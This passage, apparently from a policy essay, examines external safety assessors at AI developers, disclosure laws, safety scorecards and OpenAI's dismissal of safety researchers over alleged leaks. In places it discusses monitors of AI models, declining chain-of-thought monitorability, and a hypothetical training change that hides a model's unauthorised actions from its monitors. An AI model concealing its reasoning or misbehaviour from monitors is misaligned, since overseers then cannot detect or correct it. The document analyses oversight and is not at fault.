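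Suppose that Apollo is assessing the model from the earlier hypothetical memo. An engineer mentions over coffee that the new training penalised the model for writing about unauthorised actions in its reasoning, which puts the reported fall from 6% to 2% in doubt. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell assessors things that they have not raised with management, so a remark like this is plausible. It could fail to reach the public at several points:

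1. **The conversation.** If the engineer is not on the approved list, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before they discuss the subject properly. The engineer may then decide to say no more, especially as OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact at the company in October.
2. **The attestation.** Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal confirmation that the information is true. OpenAI can decline. Apollo may then say that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.
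3. **The records.** To establish the finding independently, Apollo needs records of how OpenAI trained the model. Its agreement covers records of relevant changes to training, but if the crucial file is missing, the assessors have to know enough to ask for it.
4. **The redactions.** OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and a training method is a trade secret. The conclusion could survive without the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.
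5. **The delay.** A correct and complete report is of little use to customers if it appears after they have already relied on the 2% figure.

At worst, the public report might say only that OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about training. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether the problem was serious. If Transluce had found the problem, the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release, would still receive its unredacted findings.

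OpenAI could make the process more credible by answering each attestation request within a week and letting assessors publish how many it declined. It could also attest only to what the training penalised and keep the rest of the method secret.

An attestation is only the company's word. In August OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted. METR noticed no sign of redaction, but three people could not check 1,300 very long transcripts by hand.

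### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR, Transluce and AVERI refuse payment from the companies they assess to protect their independence, but they still rely on those companies for computing. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its August investigation, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. This support is less tempting than cash because assessors can't use it to pay salaries, but an assessor that needs it can't easily do without the company's goodwill.

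Other assessors have closer ties. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on the results. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might consider such a purchase again.

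Assessors' dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than money. METR said in its August report that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. METR was unusually candid in admitting this, and other assessors are likely to feel the same pressure whether or not they say so.

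Apollo Research's position shows how little bargaining power assessors have. In September it argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) added that the assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. In November Apollo accepted a narrower arrangement. This was probably sensible, because refusing would have left it with even less access, and it kept the right to explain the limits publicly. But OpenAI could set the terms because it had no obligation to admit anyone.

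Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that the industry could pool the money for audits, so that no assessor depends on a single company for its income. This would not stop a developer from refusing to readmit an assessor whose report it disliked. Long contracts would help, as would publishing the reasons for ending one early. But a developer could still decline to sign another contract unless the law required it to admit assessors, as some proposed audit laws would.

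## Choosing what to publish and whether to consult the public

Most launches so far have had no embedded assessors, so the public relies mainly on documents the company writes about itself. A company can publish its rules, its evidence about a particular model, the reasoning behind a decision, and the disagreement about it.

### Rules, evidence, reasoning and disagreement

Suppose the company in the hypothetical memo required a monitor to stop at least 90% of test attacks before a launch.

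| What it publishes | Example | What outsiders can check | What it gives away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | The monitor must stop 90% of test attacks | Whether the rule is strict, and whether the company later weakens it | Very little to an attacker, but critics can hold the company to it |
| Evidence | The monitor stopped 94% | Whether the model met the rule, if the figure is true | How capable the model is, and roughly how weak the safeguard is |
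| Reasoning | The missed attacks share one cause, which the company can fix after the launch | Whether the argument makes sense, and later whether the fix arrived | Product plans, and a hint about the weakness |
| Disagreement | The head of testing wanted two more weeks | Whether managers overrode someone who knew the system well | Little that a thief could use, but plenty for journalists and litigants |

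Readers who saw only the rule and the evidence would think this launch was easy to justify, because 94% is more than 90%. They wouldn't learn that the head of testing wanted to wait.

Developers mostly publish safety frameworks, which contain rules, and system cards, which accompany new models and contain mainly test results. These documents can be candid, as when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour would be harder to detect than its predecessor's. OpenAI also published some of its reasoning about Astra, but not what its Safety Advisory Group recommended. The public learned that the board's safety committee had twice asked for delays only because Zico Kolter testified about it in a lawsuit.

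Companies have a good reason to keep disagreement private, since people speak less freely when they expect strangers to read what they said. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public, and the Fed now releases them after about five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found signs that members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and the better preparation seemed to matter more.

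An AI developer could publish after a much shorter delay, because its product plans go out of date in weeks. Six months after the launch described in the memo, the company should have fixed the monitor, and publishing the objection would do it little harm beyond embarrassment.

### Models that only staff can use

Outsiders know least about the models a company uses internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list of things to report about any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems. Unlike the definition from Stix and colleagues, this category includes models that customers can also use.

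| Category | Examples of what the company would report | Why it might hesitate | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; what share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn its research strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and the public later, or publish rounded figures |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering | Rivals learn how it works, and critics may object to how little people supervise | General summary for the public, details for trusted outsiders |
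| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has tried to defeat them | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to get round the controls | Redacted public account, with sensitive documents sent securely to assessors |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Weak procedures look bad | Public summary, with confidential review of the details |

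Charnock and colleagues would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The public would get a general report, while independent evaluators such as METR and regulators such as the EU's AI Office would get more detail. For companies unwilling to do everything at once, the paper picks out four items as valuable and fairly cheap:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
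- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how

The paper distinguishes between training a model to behave well and the safeguards that detect bad behavior. It argues that describing the training will rarely expose a weakness, while describing a monitor might. If so, companies that keep all their safety training secret are mostly protecting a commercial advantage. The distinction is less clear when a description of the training would also help someone undo it.

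The 2026 Hugging Face breach showed that general summaries can leave out important details. OpenAI gave a reassuring figure for unmonitored agent traffic, less than 0.1%, but readers could not tell from it which tests ran without some of the monitors. A regulator with the detailed version would have had a better chance of noticing those tests.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify the reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later embarrass them, but that works only if someone can eventually check it. METR has since done some checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal use across several companies. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a duty to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices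 closely. Nearly everything on their list is a rule or a piece of evidence, so a company could answer every question without revealing that its safety staff had objected to a deployment.

### Safety research that stays inside

Companies also decide whether to share what their safety researchers discover. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay from 2025, argues that keeping this work private slows everyone down. A company may release a model that a rival's unpublished technique would have made safer. Each company has to solve the same problem separately. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat that work or skip an obvious question because they assume someone inside is already working on it.

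Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this research. Details of a successful attack on a released model would help attackers, and a method for understanding models may also show how to make them more capable. Busy teams may not have time to write papers. According to the essay, ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished work.

The essay also suggests motives that no company would advertise. A company might want to be the only one with a safe product, or to have an advantage when regulation tightens. It might hide a technique that works but costs too much, because critics would ask why it wasn't using it. The essay presents these motives as speculation, but it cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

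Staff accounts differ, even within one company. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of its research on existential risk is published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large group that works mainly on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao thought that he himself might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure.

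The essay cites an April 2025 Financial Times report of a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy to the essay's author. One said the company published safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The author's impression was that Anthropic still gave some weight to commercial costs. The other researcher said teams often weigh the usefulness of publishing against the effort. All this comes from a few people the author could reach, and some of it dates from 2023.

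Companies could share research with one another without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods of making models safer. If it did, OpenAI could tell the other three how it trained Astra to refuse more cybersecurity requests, without telling the attackers who make those requests. But OpenAI would lose a selling point, which may be why the agreement seems to leave such methods out.

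### What the law requires

California and the EU now require some disclosure. Both deal with secrets mainly by letting officials see more than the public does.

| | What the public gets | What only officials get | What the company may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Summaries of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents | From public documents, trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
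| The EU's AI Act and code of practice, since August 2025 | Summaries of the framework and of the reports on each model, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks | The framework and model reports themselves, and reports of serious incidents | From the public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that redacts a public document must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. Avoiding embarrassment is not a permitted reason, but "trade secret" is broad enough to cover much embarrassing material. A company could probably remove the launch dates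 from the memo. Removing the disagreement between the two managers would be harder to justify, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose it.

The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The code requires companies to explain more of their reasoning than SB 53 does. A company's report to the AI Office must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, and must describe how it has used the model internally. European officials can therefore read reasoning that the public may see only in summary. Charnock and colleagues still find both regimes vague about internal use, because neither specifies exactly what a company should disclose.

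SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. This addresses a complaint from Stelling and colleagues, who found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to have a framework that covers internal use and to provide confidential quarterly summaries of the risk.

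None of these laws requires an independent auditor to check what a company publishes, but a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the developer's size. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal requirement of this kind.

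Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan has revised it and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, and leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Two newer proposals go further. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

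Audits may come sooner by agreement. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have told the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep the pledge by signing a contract with an auditor on the day of the deadline.

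### Asking the public

Publishing documents lets people judge a decision but gives them no part in it. When companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how a model should behave.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, what principles an AI system should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

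The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", the kind of document that Anthropic uses to train its models. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own version. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other in language and maths.

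The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle on respect for disability rights from the research.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a comparable exercise, which it calls collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements but rejected other proposed changes, including a looser rule on political content tailored to particular groups.

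This exercise had a more direct effect than Anthropic's because it changed the rules for models already in use. The company still chose the questions and decided which answers to accept, much as the managers at Siemens picked the winners of their consultation. It may have had a good reason to reject the looser political rule, but a company that accepts only the public advice it agrees with learns about public opinion without giving up any control.

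Neither exercise covered deployment strategy, such as whether to release a model, how long to test it or how much risk to accept in return for its benefits. The question of how much risk to accept may suit public consultation well, because people can discuss it without access to secret information. Companies have also made little progress on it alone. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks in their study scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and that many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

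A company that asked the public how much risk of disaster to accept would struggle to get a useful answer. People are bad at comparing very small probabilities, and a company that can't measure the chance of a disaster can't apply a numerical limit to it. It could ask the public a simpler question, such as whether it should launch a model when its own testers want more time. A few dozen randomly chosen people could hear both sides over a weekend and answer before any particular launch was at stake.

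Voters have views on how fast companies should develop AI. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown. Politicians will probably ask voters about this if companies don't.

### Scoring openness

Several groups turn companies' disclosures into scores. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Three companies failed, including xAI, which didn't answer the institute's survey.

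The index grades each company in six areas and averages the results. Anthropic's grade breaks down as follows:

| Area | Grade | What the panel mainly looked at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | Reports of the company's own tests and of outside ones |
| Current harms | B- | Public safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military use |
| Safety frameworks | B- | The published framework |
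| Existential safety | D+ | Plans, research and internal controls for extreme risks |
| Governance and accountability | B | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies and track record |
| Information sharing | B+ | How much the company discloses, and its dealings with policymakers |

Anthropic scored highest on information sharing and lowest on preparing for extreme risks. Its six letter grades average about 2.55 on the Future of Life Institute's numerical scale. (The official figure is 2.66 because the panel's scores are not rounded to letters first.) Without information sharing, the average falls to 2.4, which is still a C+. So Anthropic didn't earn its grade by openness alone, but much of the evidence in the other areas also comes from what it chose to publish. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

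Some of the indicators are also questionable measures of openness. Under information sharing, companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence before it is safe. A company could therefore disclose everything and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. One of the seven panellists also runs Encode, which campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring. Neither the institute's role in the statement nor the panellist's role at Encode makes the grades wrong.

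The December 2025 study of frameworks by Stelling and colleagues has a narrower aim. It scored the commitments in twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again came first, with only 34%. The median was 18%, and the AI company Cohere came last with 8%.

The study states that it measures whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Anthropic's score shows that its document described such an executive, but not whether that person had ever stopped a launch. At the time, the role belonged to a co-founder with a large stake in the company.

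A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying its peers' strongest commitment on every point, without running a new test or hiring anyone. A careful company with a short document would score badly.

Legal penalties discourage companies from copying each other's strict promises, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The same penalties also encourage vague wording, since a promise that the company "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. Such a promise scores badly in the study, but a fine would hurt the company more.

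Two cases in the index show how far a company's practice can differ from its documents. The panel found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but noted that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI had the best result for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. The panel considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the Hugging Face breach happened the next month.

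The panel could hardly have predicted the breach from published documents, though it did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before widespread use began. An auditor with access to the company's records could have asked which monitors were running during the tests. Audits could improve the scores if each auditor picked ten promises from a company's framework and published how many the company had kept.

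## Responding to a suspected leak

Audits and embedded assessments depend on employees who explain the company's systems to outsiders, and those employees could easily share too much. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over how they had handled sensitive information, and the two sides still disagree about why.

### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during its August investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation and handled talks with other companies about keeping AI models monitorable. Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

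| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 September | The Information publishes an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised |
| 10–11 September | Balesni and Korbak post publicly about the dangers of AI and about OpenAI |
| About 28 September to 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council |
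| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals in a public statement |
| 22 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's security staff had asked to see the researchers' phones |
| 16 November | OpenAI names METR as one of four embedded assessors |

According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the Journal's first report said the three researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. That day, OpenAI said only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

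KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* quotes the company's statement of 9 October at length. In it, OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". But Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

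All three had openly criticised the industry in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes Balesni putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI kept them on for more than two weeks after these posts, which fits its claim that it tolerates criticism. But a company looking for another reason to remove its critics might also have waited, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

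The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry and that it was finalising contracts with assessors, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping METR, but it did not do so in November.

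The approved list for Apollo Research's team covers only the November pilot. OpenAI does not appear to have announced general rules on contact with outsiders, and METR does not appear to have commented on the dismissals.

### Accusations and answers

OpenAI has not published its accusations. The first three rows of this table rely on what the researchers say the company told them. The last row relies on the Journal's 22 October report, as described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

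| Accusation | Answer | Agreed | Disputed | Undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak communicated with METR in an unacceptable way | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | OpenAI had brought METR in, and he dealt with it | Whether he broke a rule | What he told METR |
| Balesni talked too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies; he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details | He shared some material outside OpenAI | Whether he stayed within his permission | What he shared, and with whom |
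| Wang accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and left it on after she asked to lose it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | She had access and opened a message | Whether this justified dismissal | What the message said, and whether OpenAI accepts that it was an accident |
| Some of the three used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved for this | The letter came out two weeks earlier and does not mention Signal | Nothing on record | Unclear | What the messages said |

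OpenAI has confirmed very few details about the dismissals. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says the head of safety told him in person that he was dismissed for his communication with METR. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI gave him only part of its case, but he has nothing in writing to compare with OpenAI's public statement.

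The researchers' explanations could all be accurate without addressing what OpenAI considers the main offence. They say that rumours also connect them with a shared board-level memo, which nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. The company may have good reasons for saying so little, since a detailed account could reveal the information it wants to protect, harm the three researchers in their next jobs, or complicate a lawsuit. But OpenAI could name the rule and the kind of information involved without doing much harm.

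OpenAI calls its policies on sensitive information "clear", while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. Both descriptions could be right, because a company can clearly forbid sharing secrets without specifying which facts an invited investigator may hear.

The Signal messages went to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which took part in METR's August investigation. According to EconoTimes, Redwood and METR also spent three weeks that summer testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Some OpenAI staff therefore had approved reasons to talk to Redwood, though not necessarily to Greenblatt or on Signal. People often set messages to disappear to limit what someone could read on a stolen phone. But once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained a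 secret. The Journal reported that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

### How the Astra leak hurt safety work

The three deny being the source for The Information's article. They say they had every reason not to leak, because the article undermined their attempt to agree with other companies on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write out in words, so they would have less to read if a model did more of its reasoning in internal numbers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper that the three helped to write, argued that reading a model's reasoning can help detect risks but is imperfect and may be fragile. If one company gains an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, its rivals will be tempted to follow, so Balesni was trying to get commitments from several companies.

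The letter doesn't explain how the article did its damage, but there are several likely ways. Companies can agree on a limit more easily before any of them knows what it would lose. Once rivals read that a leading model relies on a secret technique, they have a reason to look for it, even if the article omits the details. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Each company also has to reveal something about its plans in the talks, and its representatives will probably reveal less after seeing a competitor's method in the press.

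The article also had some public value, because it suggested a possible cause for the drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported two days later. An employee could reasonably think the public should know this. But an employee who leaked alone would be weighing that benefit against damage to talks they might know nothing about.

A leak also throws suspicion on people whose job is to talk to outsiders. Suppose 100 employees know about a technique and ten of them regularly deal with safety organisations. Even if each of the ten is five times as likely to be the source as each of the other 90, there is only a 36% chance that the source is among the ten, and less than a 4% chance that it is any particular one of them.

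It could still make sense to investigate those ten first. But if the company searches only their phones, it will find only their breaches of minor rules, even if the other 90 break the same rules just as often. If it then punishes every breach it finds, it will punish people with outside contacts more than others for the same conduct. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the Astra article prompted its investigation, or whether it asked to see anyone else's phone.

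### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In the closest precedent, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays the original report. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

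Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and algorithmic secrets. He said he sent the memo to some of the directors after a serious security incident and received an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

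The alleged leak involved a different document, in which Aschenbrenner listed ideas on safety and security for future systems. He said he removed anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that colleagues often did the same at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, since the company had already publicly set his team a four-year deadline to work out how to control superintelligence.

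OpenAI denied any connection with the memo. A spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She also said that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, and had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

Either side may have had other motives. The Decoder describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive five months earlier. Aschenbrenner also had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a dismissed critic rather than a leaker.

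In both cases safety staff shared material with outsiders, said they had removed the sensitive parts, and believed they were following normal practice. OpenAI said both times that the staff's concerns had nothing to do with its decision. Aschenbrenner's case is easier to assess because he described the document and the line OpenAI objected to. If he is right about that line, the leak did little harm, and the company punished him partly for warning its directors. He may have left out something worse, but OpenAI has not publicly identified anything.

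OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak, although he had wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely. An employee can favour strict protection for weights and training methods and still want outside experts to comment on a safety plan. A company that treats everyone with outside contacts as a security risk may lose some of the people who care most about security.

### The chilling effect

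Dismissing someone for leaking is meant to discourage leaks, but it has a chilling effect if it also discourages useful conversations that the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues say this is happening at OpenAI. In their view, if conduct that was normal in September can lead to dismissal in October, their former colleagues have to guess what is allowed.

An employee usually gains very little from telling METR about a possible flaw, but could lose their job and unvested shares. If employees know that OpenAI dismissed a colleague for disclosing a particular training method, they can avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. If they know only that the colleague dealt with METR and lost the company's trust, their safest choice is to avoid METR. A vague explanation therefore discourages harmless contact more than a specific one does.

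In the model used earlier, a circle of 50 people catches a serious flaw 92% of the time, as long as anyone who notices it speaks up. If half of those who notice it keep quiet, the figure falls to 72%. The company would then need about 101 people to get back to 92%, which would raise the risk of a leak within a year from about 5% to almost 10%. So a company that frightens staff to protect secrets could have to either miss more flaws or tell more people.

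Research on silence at work suggests that many people keep concerns to themselves even without a frightening example. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% could recall feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The employees mentioned fear of a bad reputation or a damaged relationship somewhat more often than fear of punishment. Joel Brockner's research on layoffs found that the remaining employees react better when managers explain the decision well. The comparison with OpenAI is loose because a layoff involves no accusation. Neither body of research measures how staff react when a company dismisses a colleague for mishandling information.

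There is no public measurement of a chilling effect at OpenAI either. The claim comes from people the company dismissed, who can't observe their former colleagues at work and have a reason to describe the damage as serious. But current employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly, so their silence is weak evidence against the claim.

OpenAI could check whether fear had grown among its staff by comparing the number of safety concerns and requests to consult outsiders before and after October 2026. A fall might mean that there was less to report, so the company would also need an anonymous survey run by someone else. Nearly a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. If a much higher share of OpenAI's signers were anonymous in the next open letter, that would suggest to outsiders that fear had grown.

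### A procedure for suspected leaks

Much of the uncertainty in these cases comes from facts that nobody wrote down or that OpenAI has not disclosed. Six steps would reduce it, but each has drawbacks.

| Step | What it would have clarified in 2026 | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules on outside contacts | Whether the policy covered the conduct at issue | Work in advance, and delay when something new happens |
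| A named approver | Whether anyone had permission to share the material | Hours or days for each request, and one more person who knows |
| A record of what staff share | What METR, other companies and Greenblatt received | A log worth stealing, and more guarded conversations |
| A reviewer independent of the managers criticised | Whether the people who decided had a stake in the result | One or more weeks, and more people who see the evidence |
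| Sanctions scaled to harm and intent | Why OpenAI chose dismissal over a warning | Weaker deterrence |
| Reasons in writing | Which accusations the three had to answer | A document that could leak or end up in court |

The rules should specify which organisations employees may talk to, about what and on which apps. They can't cover every situation. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, was unlike anything OpenAI had done before. So the rules also need a default for new situations, such as asking the approver first.

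This only works if the approver answers quickly. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, and a two-day wait for permission could have used up a third of that time. During an investigation, the approver could clear whole categories at the start, such as all records of the agents' actions, and answer other questions within a few hours. Balesni says senior people supported his work with other companies, but supporting a project is different from approving a particular document. With a named approver, he or OpenAI could have settled whether the document was approved by producing one message.

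The record of a document can be a copy of what the employee sent. A note of the people and subjects is probably enough for a call, since a full transcript would make people cautious and give a thief more to steal. The company should delete the records after a fixed period unless there is an investigation. It also has to exempt reports to regulators and conversations with lawyers, because a log of those would show managers which employees had complained about them.

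Even a thorough internal investigation can look unfair if the investigators report to managers whom the suspects have criticised. OpenAI has not disclosed who made the final decision in 2026. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have appointed an outside lawyer to review the case, with technical help to judge how sensitive the information was. Any director who had discussed the work with Balesni would have had to stand aside. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September and founded the research group that METR grew out of, would probably have had to stand aside too.

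The company can protect its secrets during the review by suspending a suspect's access on the first day, while continuing to pay them. This matters most when someone seems to be copying files for a rival, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did. Suspension is also frightening, but the company can reverse it if the suspicion proves wrong.

Sanctions should depend on what the person meant to do and how much harm they did or risked. In Wang's case, if her account is complete, the proper response was to remove her access and find out why IT hadn't done so earlier. If she had deliberately searched an executive's email, dismissal would be much easier to defend.

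A company should also be more lenient towards people who report their own mistakes. Otherwise the next employee who opens the wrong message will tell nobody, and the company won't learn that its access controls are broken. But some people may take more risks if they expect only a warning, so dismissal should remain the normal response to deliberately taking weights or training methods, even if the company recovers them in time.

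Written reasons can be specific without repeating the secret. A made-up letter shows how:

> On 4 May you sent an outside assessor a file describing an unreleased training method. Our policy on outside contacts requires permission to send such files, and you did not ask for it. We found no sign that the file went any further. This is a formal warning, and you can appeal to the board's safety committee within ten days.

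If this letter leaked, readers would learn only that the company has an unreleased training method, which they would have assumed anyway. The employee would know what to contest. Colleagues could see a shorter version without the name, and would learn that they may still talk to assessors if they get permission for files like this one. The company's lawyers might object that a written reason limits what the company can argue in court, but a written reason also makes it harder for managers to change their explanation.

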